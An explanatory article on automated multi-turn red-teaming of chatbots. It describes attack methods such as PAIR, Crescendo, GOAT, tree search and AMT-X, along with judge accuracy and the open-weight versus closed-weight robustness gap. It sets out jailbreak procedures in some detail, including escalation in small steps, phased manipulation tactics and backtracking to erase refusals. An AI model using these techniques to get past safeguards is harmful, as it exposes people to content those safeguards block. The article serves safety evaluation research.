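# Automated multi-turn red-teaming of language models and the measured robustness gap between commercial closed-weight and open-weight models

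## What is being tested and what is being compared

Automated multi-turn red-teaming tests whether a chatbot keeps refusing harmful requests when someone repeatedly tries to get around its refusals. Red-teaming means searching a system for weaknesses as an attacker would. In the automated multi-turn version, a language model plays the attacker in a conversation with the model under test. It tries to get a harmful response, reads each refusal and tries again. Usually another model judges whether the attempt worked.

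Published tests of this kind mostly find that open-weight models comply with requests they should refuse more often than the best closed-weight models do. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A closed-weight model is a commercial model whose parameters are private, and customers can use it only through services its developer controls or licenses. Scores vary widely within both groups, and the groups overlap considerably. Interpreting the difference requires knowing where refusals come from and exactly what system the tester was talking to.

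### How a chat model comes to refuse

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts. Most of the adjusting happens in pretraining, when the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text and other material over weeks or months. The result, called a base model, continues whatever text it is given. If someone types in a question, it may answer or it may write more questions, and it has no particular tendency to refuse requests.

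Turning this into an assistant takes further training. In instruction tuning, developers show the model requests paired with good answers. Many then add reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's outputs and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that more than 100 experts helped guide, describes this as the main way of making models helpful and harmless, but warns that human approval is a flawed stand-in for good behaviour.

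Refusal training is the part of this later training that teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. It can be done on a small scale. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), a paper on language models that call outside tools, describes training a model on 80 harmful requests, each paired with one of eight short refusals, and 80 harmless instructions paired with ordinary answers. The model went through the set three times. The harmless examples presumably keep the model from learning to refuse everything.

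Large developers mostly don't publish the data they use to train refusals, so outsiders can observe how a model behaves but not how it was trained to refuse. The behavior varies. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a study of how to reduce unnecessary refusals, found that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with roughly 70% of clearly harmful requests. Mistral had already tuned this small open-weight model to follow instructions. xAI, which develops the Grok models, writes that its models "naturally tend to refuse malicious requests even without any safety-specific training data" (quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). xAI gives no figure for this, and the Mistral result is a reason not to assume that it holds for models in general.

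However a developer brings refusal about, it ends up in the weights. Anyone who downloads the model gets the refusals along with everything else.

### Jailbreaks, and the trouble with plain requests

A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, designed to get past an AI system's safeguards and obtain harmful content. Some jailbreaks use a language that was rare in the training data. Others break a harmful task into questions that each look innocent. They can work because the model learned from examples to refuse, and that training may not extend to requests that look very different from those examples.

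In adversarial training, developers construct attacks that make a model misbehave, then train the model to handle those attacks properly. Bengio and colleagues point out that this only works against failures of which the developer has specific examples. Red-teaming supplies those examples, but attackers keep finding new jailbreaks against the newest models, and one crowd-sourcing effort gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks.

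A simpler reason to test with adversaries is that plain requests alone can make a model look much safer than it is. Two tests by FAR.AI, a research organisation that stress-tests AI systems, show this. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) put harmful requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model blocked every direct request, but between 98% and 100% of jailbreak attacks succeeded in every domain. Six months later, in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that the Kimi model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests and with up to 99.4% under attack. The attacks in these tests did not need an attacker model to steer a conversation, so the figures do not measure how either model performs over many turns.

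Benchmarks also differ on this point. HarmBench is a collection of several hundred harmful requests. The original evaluation applies 16 attack methods to these requests, while the HELM Safety leaderboard, whose results appear in Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench*, sends each request unmodified. A "HarmBench score" could come from either evaluation. MLCommons, an industry consortium, acknowledges in *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* that its own test consists of artificial single prompts and "does not test sustained interactions".

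### Attacker, target and judge

In an automated multi-turn test, an attacker model writes adversarial messages to the model under test, called the target model. The attacker revises its messages after each reply. A judge, which may be a model, a fixed rule or a person, decides whether a reply counts as a successful attack.

In a hypothetical test, a tester lists 20 harmful goals, one of which is to obtain a usable scam message that poses as a bank. The attacker model opens the conversation, and the target model refuses. The attacker model revises its approach in response and tries again. This time the target model gives some general remarks about fraud, which the judge does not count as a success because the goal was a usable message. In response to the fourth message, the target model writes the scam, and the judge records a success. The attacker model then starts a new conversation for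 the next goal.

Suppose that by the end it has succeeded on 7 of the 20 goals. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attacks tried:

ASR = 7 / 20 = 35%

The same attacker model, run against a second target model with the same 20 goals and the same judge, succeeds on 13 goals, for an ASR of 65%. The gap between the two target models is 30 percentage points. With only 20 goals, reversing one disputed verdict changes a model's ASR by five percentage points.

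In a single-turn test, where the tester sends each goal as one message and takes the first reply, the first model might have failed on one goal instead of seven, even though the model itself was unchanged. The attack success rate (ASR) therefore depends on the judge and on how many turns and retries are allowed, as well as on the model.

### Weights, hosting and filters

The labels "commercial" and "open", often used to describe the gap, combine three facts that can vary separately: whether the developer has released the weights, who runs the model during the test, and whether external filters are in place. An external filter is a separate classifier or rule that blocks a message before it reaches the model, or a reply before it reaches the user. Unlike refusal training, it is not part of the model's weights. Bengio and colleagues use OpenAI's products to illustrate the difference between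 a model and a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access, so an attack on ChatGPT targets all of these at once.

The word "commercial" does little to distinguish the two groups, since companies make both kinds of model and may sell access to either. The Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro as an open-weight model on 24 October 2026 but planned to publish the weights later, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that the model was already available in Moonshot's apps and through its API, which lets programs send requests to a model running on the company's own machines. Moonshot had promised the weights by 4 November, and Maier wrote that until then "open-weight" described an intention. DeepSeek-V4-Pro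 was also available through DeepSeek's official API, which Struppek and colleagues used for all their attacks on it, so they did not need to run the model themselves.

An open-weight model can also come with filters. Microsoft's Foundry cloud service offers models from many companies, and the classic version filters both the prompts and the replies of text models by default. For two of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.2 models that accept images, the filters check the text but not the images, according to Microsoft's documentation. Customers can switch the filtering off for an individual deployment, as Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)* explains. A tester could therefore test the same weights with Microsoft's filters on, with them off, or on the tester's own computer with filters of the tester's choice, possibly none.

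Closed-weight models don't always run with a full set of filters. Developers who use Google's closed-weight Gemini models through the Gemini API can set filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material, dangerous content and jailbreak attempts. For Gemini 2.5 and later, these filters are off by default because, according to Google's *Safety settings*, the model's inherent safety covers most uses. A researcher who keeps the defaults is therefore testing something fairly close to the bare model. However, Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* also lists built-in protections against severe harms, including cyberattacks and dangerous weapons, which apply to every prompt and response and which no customer can disable. Red-teamers care a great deal about these subjects, so the label "filters off" can mislead in a test of Gemini.

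All three facts can change at once within a single comparison. In *Toward a safer future* (2026), which launched a safety ranking, the testing firm Artificial Analysis says it accessed proprietary models through their makers' own services and ran open-weight models locally, without safety classifiers. This set-up is sensible because it imitates what a motivated person could get hold of, but it is much weaker as a comparison of training. If an open-weight model scores worse, the cause could be its refusal training, the missing classifiers or both, and only a test that changes nothing but the classifiers can separate them.

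### What a developer can still change

Releasing a model's weights matters partly because developers can't repair an open-weight model after release as they can a closed-weight one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this by comparing two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed-weight model, and returned to an earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot recall gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that is downloaded more than 3 million times a month.

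Sites that host a model can remove it, which discourages casual users, but copies remain wherever people have saved them. The developer can also publish a corrected version, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that this helps only if the developers who build on the model adopt it.

An attack success rate measured on a hosted service may no longer hold a week later, because the operator may have changed the model or its filters. A rate measured on a released checkpoint, which is one saved version of the weights, still applies to any copy of that checkpoint.

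A company can fix a model it hosts, but it may not do so. One of the jailbreaks that Struppek and colleagues used on DeepSeek-V4-Pro had already circulated on social media as an attack on its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked unmodified on the new model, with a 100% success rate. They present this as a danger of open-weight releases, which it is for copies that people have already downloaded. But they ran the attack on DeepSeek's own service, where the company could have added a filter against it.

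Anyone who has a model's weights can also attack it by means other than conversation, such as retraining it to be harmful. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* examines this kind of retraining. Conversational tests therefore measure only part of an open-weight model's vulnerability.

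## How an automated attacker works through a conversation

Published attack methods share the same basic loop between attacker, target and judge, and differ mainly in what they carry over from one round to the next. Step by step, a test runs like this:

1. The tester takes a harmful goal from the list and sets an attempt budget, which is the number of turns, branches and restarts the attacker may use on that goal.
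2. The attacker model writes a message and sends it to the target model.
3. The target model replies.
4. The judge scores the reply against the goal.
5. If the score reaches the success threshold, the program records a success and moves to the next goal.
6. If the budget has run out, the program records a failure and moves on.
7. Otherwise the attacker model reads the reply and the score. It either revises its approach or backtracks, which means deleting the last exchange and trying something else at the same point. The loop then returns to step 2.

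*AutoAdv* (Reddy, Zagula and Saban, 2025) is close to this basic version. Its attacker model rewrites a harmful request and sends it to the target. If the judge finds that the attempt failed, the attacker model uses the target's refusal to write a follow-up in the same conversation, up to a fixed number of turns. The program also has a memory that records the types of framing and the settings that worked, so that the attacker can reuse them on later goals. The order of testing can therefore affect the results, because an attacker that has already worked through 50 goals, or through another target model, starts the next one with a record of what worked unless the tester resets the memory.

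### One prompt many times, or one long conversation

Researchers call both PAIR and Crescendo iterative, but the target model experiences them very differently.

PAIR, short for Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement, repeatedly refines a single prompt. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, gave the attacker model a full record of its earlier prompts, the replies and the scores. The target model received only the latest prompt, as the first message of a new chat, so an earlier refusal could not make it more likely to refuse again. Although the attacker's side looks like a conversation, PAIR is a single-turn attack with many attempts.

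Chao and colleagues ran 30 separate streams for each goal, with at most three tries per stream, so the target received up to 90 prompts per goal. They preferred many short streams because most successes came on the first or second try. In streams of more than 50 tries, the attacker model tended to get stuck in a loop. PAIR succeeded on 88% of 100 goals against Vicuna and on 4% against Llama-2, both open-weight models. Its success rate against closed-weight models ranged from 0% for Claude 2 to 73% for Gemini Pro. These models are long out of date, but the result is an early example of success rates varying widely within both groups.

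*Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) describes Crescendo, an attack that takes place within a single conversation. It opens with a harmless question related to the goal and escalates in small steps, each building on what the target has just written. The paper compares this to the "foot-in-the-door" effect in psychology, where agreeing to a small request makes someone more likely to agree to a bigger one. No single message needs to look harmful, so the attack is hard for an input filter to catch.

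When the target refused, the researchers usually backtracked by editing the refused message, or started again if the chat interface didn't allow editing. They first ran the attack by hand, with at most four attempts per task, and then used a language model to automate it. The automated attack outperformed PAIR and three other methods by 29% to 61% on GPT-4.

A defence that works against single prompts can fail against an automated multi-turn attack. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) describes a test of circuit breakers, a defence that acts on a model's internal representations of harmful content. Earlier work had found that circuit breakers cut the average success rate of various single-turn attacks to 3.8%, but automated Crescendo attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time in this test. The attacker had up to ten turns and ten backtracks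 in each attack, so some of the difference may come from the number of tries.

By 2026, researchers mostly used Crescendo as a baseline or as a component of something larger, and the name no longer referred to a single procedure. The version in *PsychoPass* (2026) allows eight turns and two backtracks. The version in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) is mostly scripted. It sends four escalating messages from a prepared bank and then a multiple-choice question, with at most two substitutions along the way. A model that resists this scripted version may still fail against an attacker that reads its replies.

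Two implementations of the same attack can give different results even with the same turn budget. Dou and Yang (2026), in *AJAR*, compared their version of Crescendo with the one in PyRIT, a widely used red-teaming toolkit, on 200 goals. The target was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. The overall success rates were close, at 91.0% and 87.5%, but on 37 goals one version succeeded and the other failed.

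Dou and Yang also looked at why backtracking helps. A refused request that stays in the conversation is part of the target's input for every later reply, which can make it more likely to refuse again. They modified X-Teaming, an attack that combines planning with prompt revision, by adding an agent that could delete failed exchanges from the history the target receives. The success rate rose from 65% to 76%. Their version succeeded on 47 goals where the original had failed, and in 36 of those it had deleted at least one exchange first. It also failed on 25 goals where the original had succeeded. The new agent made other decisions too, so the deletions may not explain the whole improvement.

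GOAT (Generative Offensive Agent Tester), also from 2024, works within one conversation too, but has no fixed pattern of escalation. At each turn, the attacker model reasons about the last reply and picks or combines tactics from a list of known types, such as role-play or fictional framing. Zhou and Arel (2025), in *Tempest*, ran Crescendo and GOAT against GPT-4 with the same attacker model and a limit of five turns. With one attempt per goal, Crescendo succeeded on 31.7% of goals and GOAT on 46.6%. With ten attempts, the rates rose to 70.9% and 87.9%, so in this test adding attempts made more difference than changing the method.

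### What a wider search costs

An attacker can also explore several possibilities at once and drop the weak ones. This is a tree search, and dropping the weak branches is called pruning.

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) describes TAP, or Tree of Attacks with Pruning, which adds branching and pruning to PAIR. In each round, the attacker model writes several variations of a prompt, and an evaluator model removes the unpromising ones before they reach the target. The program sends the rest, scores the replies and keeps only the best prompts for the next round. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) describes this as beam search, a tree search that keeps a fixed number of candidates at each level. PAIR corresponds to a single chain in this tree. In both methods, the target receives each prompt separately, with no conversation history.

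Mehrotra and colleagues tested TAP with either branching or pruning removed. Without branching, the success rate against GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%. Without pruning, it stayed within 12 percentage points of the full method, but the target received nearly twice as many queries.

Tempest applies the same idea to conversations. Each branch is a conversation in progress, and the attacker model writes several possible next messages for it. The judge scores every reply from 0 to 10 for harmful content. The program adds up the scores along each branch, keeps the branches with the highest totals and stops when a reply scores 10. It also collects partial answers from all the branches, so the attacker can use information from one conversation in another.

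The cost adds up quickly. A single conversation of five turns makes five calls to the target. Suppose instead that the attacker writes two messages for each open conversation, and that the program keeps the best three conversations after each turn:

| Turn | Open conversations | Messages for each | Calls to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
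| 5 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | | | 24 |

Without pruning, the total would be 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62. The attacker model also writes every message and the judge scores every reply, so the pruned tree takes about 72 model calls, compared with 15 for the single conversation. Later calls usually require more computation too, since each one includes the conversation so far.

Both attacks in this example are "five-turn attacks", but the tree attack has almost five times as many chances to succeed. It would be fairer to compare the tree with five separate conversations, which take 25 calls in total.

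Tempest's success rate against GPT-4 rose from 41% with one branch to 97% with five, which Zhou and Arel take as evidence for searching in parallel. But five independent attempts with a 41% chance each would succeed at least once 93% of the time (1 − 0.59⁵). Real restarts gain less than this formula predicts, because some goals are much harder than others. For example, GOAT's 46.6% success rate with one attempt would imply more than 99% with ten, but it reached 87.9%. Tempest's tree search probably adds something beyond the extra attempts, but the 56-point rise is mostly not a measure of that benefit.

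The claim that Tempest needs fewer queries is weaker. Against Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model, Tempest succeeded on 92% of goals with about 52 queries per success. Zhou and Arel list GOAT at 91% with 60 queries, which assumes making all ten attempts at six queries each. A tester would normally stop after the first success. GOAT succeeded on 55% of goals at the first attempt, so at most 45% would need later attempts, and the average could be no higher than 6 × (1 + 9 × 0.45), or about 30 queries. On this target, starting again seems to take fewer queries than Tempest's tree search. Against GPT-4, Tempest does have a clear advantage in success rate, at 97% to GOAT's 87.9%.

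An AI system called Zochi did most of the work on Tempest, including the experiments and the writing, and people checked the results. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (Young, 2025) later tested the method on ten newer models, using up to six branches.

### Planning in phases

Crescendo and GOAT decide what to do next as the conversation unfolds, so two runs on the same goal can take quite different paths. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AMT-X*, wanted an attack whose parts they could hold fixed and test separately. They divided the conversation into five phases, each with its own aim and turn budget:

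1. Learn what the target can do and what it knows about (two turns).
2. Find out what it refuses (two turns).
3. Point out inconsistencies between its stated abilities and its refusals (three turns).
4. Present the request as part of a legitimate task (two turns).
5. Ask for the complete answer (three turns).

This makes 12 turns, with a hard limit of 15 to allow for a few extensions. After each reply, the attacker model rates, in a separate call, how firmly the target refused, how cooperative it was and how much of the harmful content it disclosed. The program then applies a fixed series of rules. It moves to the next phase if the reply has met most of the current phase's checklist, or if the ratings suggest that the target is ready. If the target has already disclosed a substantial part of the answer, the program skips to the last phase. Otherwise, it moves on when the phase's turns run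 out. Only an answer that passes the last phase's checklist can count as a success.

For each message, the program chooses from a library of 31 tactics, favouring those with a good record but still trying the less tested ones. When a tactic fails badly, the program deletes the exchange from the target's view and lets the attacker try again. The target can therefore have received more messages than the final conversation shows.

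Most attacks ended early. In one run, the average attack on each target lasted between 1.3 and 4.7 turns, far fewer than the 12 planned.

Shen and colleagues then tested shortened versions of the attack on seven goals and six target models, or 42 attacks per version. With only the first two phases, 28.6% succeeded. Adding the third phase raised this to 35.7%, and adding the fourth raised it to 97.6%, the same as the full attack. Each shortened version ran only once, but the jump at the fourth phase is too large to put down to chance. Stopping before the fourth phase made the attack much weaker, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of that phase's tactics from other changes. Each added phase also gave the attacker more turns, and the version that stopped after the fourth phase could still score an early disclosure under the fifth phase's rules.

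### Rewriting the attack program

All the methods so far run a program that people wrote in advance. In *AutoRISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, April 2026), a coding agent, Claude Code, rewrites the program, which is a single Python file that generates attack prompts. A fixed harness runs the file for five minutes, sends the prompts to the target models and has three judge models score the replies. The agent reads the results, forms a hypothesis about what went wrong and edits the file. It keeps the edit if the overall score goes up and reverses it otherwise. Success rate makes up 60% of the score, and the rest rewards variety, novelty and coverage of different targets and types of harm.

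AutoRISE automates a researcher's work of designing, testing and revising attacks. The finished attacks are single prompts, so it doesn't hold a conversation with the target.

Gautam and colleagues tested whether the freedom to rewrite code mattered by running three versions against GPT-4.1 for 30 rounds each. Over the last 13 rounds, the success rate averaged 46% when the agent could change only numerical settings, 64% when it could also add new tactics as text templates, and 79% when it could freely rewrite the program.

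They also used AutoRISE to produce two fixed sets of 200 prompts and tried them on 11 models. The agent developed the Standard set against GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Grok 3 and the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2. It developed the Frontier set against two more resistant closed-weight models, GPT-5.4 and o4-mini. Five of the 11 models were held out, meaning that the agent never attacked them during development. On those five, the Standard set averaged 40.0%, 17 points above JBDistill-Bench, the strongest of eight existing sets of prompts:

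| Held-out model | Weights | JBDistill-Bench | AutoRISE Standard | AutoRISE Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | closed | 37.0% | 88.0% | 43.5% |
| Phi-4-mini | open | 41.6% | 65.0% | 41.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | open | 24.6% | 23.0% | 40.5% |
| Grok 4 | closed | 10.6% | 21.0% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | closed | 1.2% | 3.0% | 8.5% |
| Average | | 23.0% | 40.0% | 35.7% |

The 17-point average depends heavily on one model. The Standard set gained 51 points on GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller relative of a model the agent had practised on. It gained 23 points on Phi-4-mini and 10 on Grok 4, and made almost no difference on the other two. On the three held-out models from companies other than OpenAI, the Frontier set did better than the Standard set, averaging 42.2% against 36.3%.

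Developing both sets took about 15 hours and cost $116 in model usage, which almost any tester or attacker could afford.

### What the attacker needs

All the attacks described so far can work using only the target's replies. The scores come from a judge that the tester runs, so the target's developer doesn't have to provide anything beyond ordinary access. A tester can therefore run these attacks the same way on open-weight and closed-weight models.

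Backtracking also requires the attacker to be able to change the conversation history. This is easy through an API where the tester's program sends the whole conversation with each call, because the program can leave out a refused exchange. A chat app may not allow it. An attack success rate measured through the API with backtracking may therefore be higher than a person could achieve in the developer's app.

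Some other attacks need the model's weights. GCG, or Greedy Coordinate Gradient, uses calculations inside the model to find a string of text that, when added to a harmful request, makes the model comply. The string often looks like nonsense. Chao and colleagues ran GCG with about 256,000 queries per goal, which took nearly two hours on a specialised processor. PAIR took about half a minute and cost less than three cents when it attacked Vicuna. GCG can't run on a closed-weight model, so a tester has to find strings on an open-weight model and then try them on the closed-weight one.

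The attacker model must also follow instructions to attack. Chao and colleagues tried three attacker models against Vicuna. Mixtral succeeded on 88% of goals, Vicuna on 78% and GPT-3.5 on only 69%, although GPT-3.5 was the largest of the three. Chao and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 was held back by its safety training and by problems in formatting its output. Shen and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash as their attacker largely because they could turn off its adjustable filters. If a filter blocks the attacker's messages, the test records failed attacks and the target looks safer than it is.

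The attacker in AMT-X also benefits from feedback from the final judge, because the same panel of models guides the attack and decides whether it succeeded. The attacker can learn to satisfy that particular panel, so Shen and colleagues treat their success rates as an upper bound for an attacker who sees only the target's replies.

### Which models the attack was developed on

Open-weight models are practical for developing attacks because they are cheap to run, no company can suspend the researcher's account, and a saved copy stays the same between experiments. But an attack developed on open-weight models may work best on them. If a tester then uses it to compare open-weight and closed-weight models, the closed-weight models may look more robust partly because nobody adapted the attack to them.

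PAIR's attacker adapts to each target, but Chao and colleagues tested different attacker models, instructions and stream lengths with Vicuna as the target. A limit of three tries per stream suits a model that is usually jailbroken on the first or second, but it may be too low for a more resistant one. Chao and colleagues acknowledge that Llama-2 and the Claude models might require different settings or instructions.

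Reusing finished prompts makes the problem worse. PAIR succeeded on 48% of goals when it attacked GPT-4 directly, but only 27% of the PAIR prompts that had worked on Vicuna also worked on GPT-4. GCG had to develop its strings on Vicuna, and only 4% of them carried over to GPT-4. A tester who used that 4% to measure GPT-4's robustness would have greatly overestimated it.

The bias can also make closed-weight models look less robust than open-weight ones. On the AutoRISE Standard set, which the agent developed mainly against closed-weight models, the closed-weight GPT-4.1-mini scored 65 points worse than the open-weight Kimi-K2.5. On the Frontier set, the difference was three points. The agent had attacked neither model during development, and both sets used the same judges. The two comparisons differed only in the prompts and the models the agent had developed them on.

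A tester can reduce this bias by running a fresh search against every target with the same budget and by developing the attack on models from both groups. Equal budgets don't remove it completely, because the attacker's instructions and list of tactics still come from earlier work on particular models.

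## How success is judged and counted

Even if a tester runs the same search against every target model, they have to decide which replies count as successes and how many tries to allow for each goal. These decisions can widen or shrink the measured gap between two models, and in some cases reverse it.

### What a judge looks for

The simplest kind of judge, refusal matching, searches each reply for standard refusal phrases, such as "I cannot help with that", and records a success if it finds none. It takes almost no compute and always gives the same verdict on the same reply. But it also records a success when a reply contains no refusal and is still useless to the attacker, such as gibberish, a change of subject or a general lecture on the topic.

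A graded rubric measures how much the reply would help the attacker. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, have a language model rate each reply and then apply this formula:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 if the target model refused and 0 if it didn't. The other two ratings, for how specific and how convincing the reply is, run from 1 to 5, and the program rescales them to run from 0 to 1. A reply that doesn't refuse and gets 2 out of 5 for being specific (0.25) and 4 out of 5 for being convincing (0.75) scores 0.5, the average of the two. To turn such scores into an ASR, the tester has to choose a threshold, and a lower threshold counts more replies as successes.

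Other judges are models trained to classify replies as harmful or harmless, such as the HarmBench classifier and Meta's Llama Guard. Testers can also combine several judges and either take the majority verdict or require all of them to agree. People can judge replies too, but this is slow and expensive, so researchers mostly use human verdicts to check the automated judges.

### How often judges agree with people

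Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 replies from four models, covering 17 jailbreak methods. On a scale from 0 to 1, refusal matching overestimated the human rating by 0.48 on average, and the rubric overestimated it by 0.01. Refusal matching's ranking of the jailbreak methods had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so it tended to rank methods as strong when people rated them as weak. The rubric's ranking had a correlation of 0.85 with the human ranking.

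Later studies mostly found that language-model judges agreed well with human judgments. In *GuidedBench* (2025), two experts labeled 700 replies and agreed with each other on 93% of them. Three language models agreed with individual experts on 89% to 97%. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) describes a judge for multi-turn attacks that matched the majority of three experts on 98 of 100 conversations. Both the judge and the experts looked only at the target's last reply, so this method can miss harmful content that the target spread over several turns. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), the accuracy of four judges ranged from 69% to 90%.

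*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results. The researchers attacked four open-weight models and kept only the replies that one automated judge flagged as harmful. People labeled 6,642 of these replies and found 1,437 (22%) harmful. (The paper seems to have swapped the percentages for harmful and harmless replies, but the counts are clear.) On a subset split evenly between harmful and harmless replies, four other judges did only slightly better than chance on average.

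The studies differ so much partly because they tested judges on different replies. Many replies in a normal test are plain refusals, which almost any judge gets right. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left most of these out, so its figures understate how often a judge is right overall. But the ASR depends on the replies a judge flags as harmful, and most of those in this study were harmless.

The researchers also found that a majority vote by a jury of judges didn't solve the problem. On some goals, the judges were almost unanimous and still wrong. A vote can cancel out errors that judges make independently, but not errors they share.

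People can also judge replies by different criteria. The labelers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a reply as harmful if the model complied with the request, even if its instructions wouldn't work. Souly and colleagues wanted to measure how useful a reply would be to an attacker.

### How judge error changes a gap

A judge can make two kinds of error, and both affect the measured ASR. The true positive rate, or TPR, is the share of real successes that the judge calls successes. The false positive rate, or FPR, is the share of real failures that it calls successes. On average:

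observed rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

Suppose that attacks really succeed 20% of the time on model A and 60% of the time on model B, and that the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1 on both:

- Model A: 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 26%
- Model B: 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58%

The real gap is 40 percentage points, but the test shows 32. When the judge has the same error rates on both models, it multiplies the gap by TPR − FPR, which is 0.8 here. A tester who knows the error rates can undo this:

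true rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For model A, this gives (0.26 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 20%.

The judge in this example is about as accurate as the GPT-4 judge that Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) tested in *JailbreakBench*. They compared six judges with the majority verdict of three experts on 300 replies. The last column applies the formula to their error rates:

| Judge | Agreement with experts | TPR | FPR | What a real 40-point gap would look like |
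|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal matching | 56.0% | 90.9% | 64.2% | 11 points |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 39.1% | 9.0% | 12 points |
| HarmBench classifier | 78.3% | 87.3% | 26.8% | 24 points |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 89.1% | 13.2% | 30 points |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 90.9% | 10.0% | 32 points |
| Llama-3-70B | 90.7% | 94.5% | 11.6% | 33 points |

Refusal matching would hide most of the robustness gap between closed-weight and open-weight models because it counts too many failed attacks as successes. The first version of Llama Guard would also hide most of the gap, because it misses too many successful attacks.

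Judge error rates that differ between the two models cause more trouble, because they can create a gap where none exists, even when the judge's overall accuracy is the same on both. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two models that are equally easy to attack, each with a true success rate of 50%. The judge classifies 80% of the replies from each model correctly, but the measured success rates are 46% and 60%, because its true and false positive rates are 0.76 and 0.16 on the first model and 0.9 and 0.3 on the second.

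Something similar seems to have happened in a real test. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MultiBreak*, built a collection of more than 10,000 prewritten multi-turn attacks and ran it on five models with several judges. The results for two of the models, with one try per attack, were:

| Judge | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (open-weight) | GPT-4.1-mini (closed-weight) | Which looks easier to attack |
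|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 83.3% | 74.8% | DeepSeek, by 8.5 points |
| Qwen3Guard | 73.5% | 68.0% | DeepSeek, by 5.5 points |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 43.9% | 59.3% | GPT, by 15.4 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.6% | 80.4% | GPT, by 53.8 points |

The open-weight DeepSeek model looks worse than the closed-weight GPT-4.1-mini with two of the four judges and better with the other two. Song and colleagues also had people rate a sample of the replies. A GPT judge matched the human ratings on 91% of the replies from GPT-4.1-mini but on only 13% of those from the DeepSeek model, where it missed most of the harmful content. Llama Guard matched them on 79% and 77%, respectively. The published agreement and error rates imply that people rated about nine in ten of each model's sampled replies harmful, so the real gap may be very small.

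### Replies that comply only in form

A judge can be less accurate on some model families than on others because the families have different ways of not helping. Suppose the goal is a usable scam message. One model refuses in one line, which is hard to misjudge. Another replies cheerfully, repeats the task and sets out numbered headings, but fills them with general remarks about how scams work. A judge that relies on tone and layout will count the second reply as a success, even though it contains no usable scam message. It will make this mistake more often on a family that tends to deflect politely than on one that refuses bluntly.

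The opposite error also occurs. A reply can open with an apology and several warnings and then give the harmful instructions. If the judge overweights the warnings, a model family that habitually adds them will look safer than it is.

Song and colleagues found that Llama-3.1 refused briefly and directly, while GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-8B rarely refused and kept the conversation going, sometimes with a safer version of the task. The DeepSeek model sometimes mixed disclaimers with harmful advice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier study in which two judges often mistook a particular kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, an error they rarely made on other models. They also cite evidence that language models favor their own outputs when acting as judges. They recommend measuring and publishing the judge's error rates separately for each target model, which few studies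 do.

Test requests that aren't clearly harmful can also distort a comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier study, where models complied with 31% to 52% of them without any jailbreak. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Only one of the ten requests about political activities clearly broke OpenAI's rules. If both models answer such requests, as they reasonably might, each gets the same extra successes and the gap between them shrinks.

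### Whether jailbroken answers lose quality

Some jailbreaks make a model comply but also make its answers worse. Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce a published result in which translating requests into Scots Gaelic had a 43% success rate against GPT-4, but the replies they got were mostly empty or incoherent.

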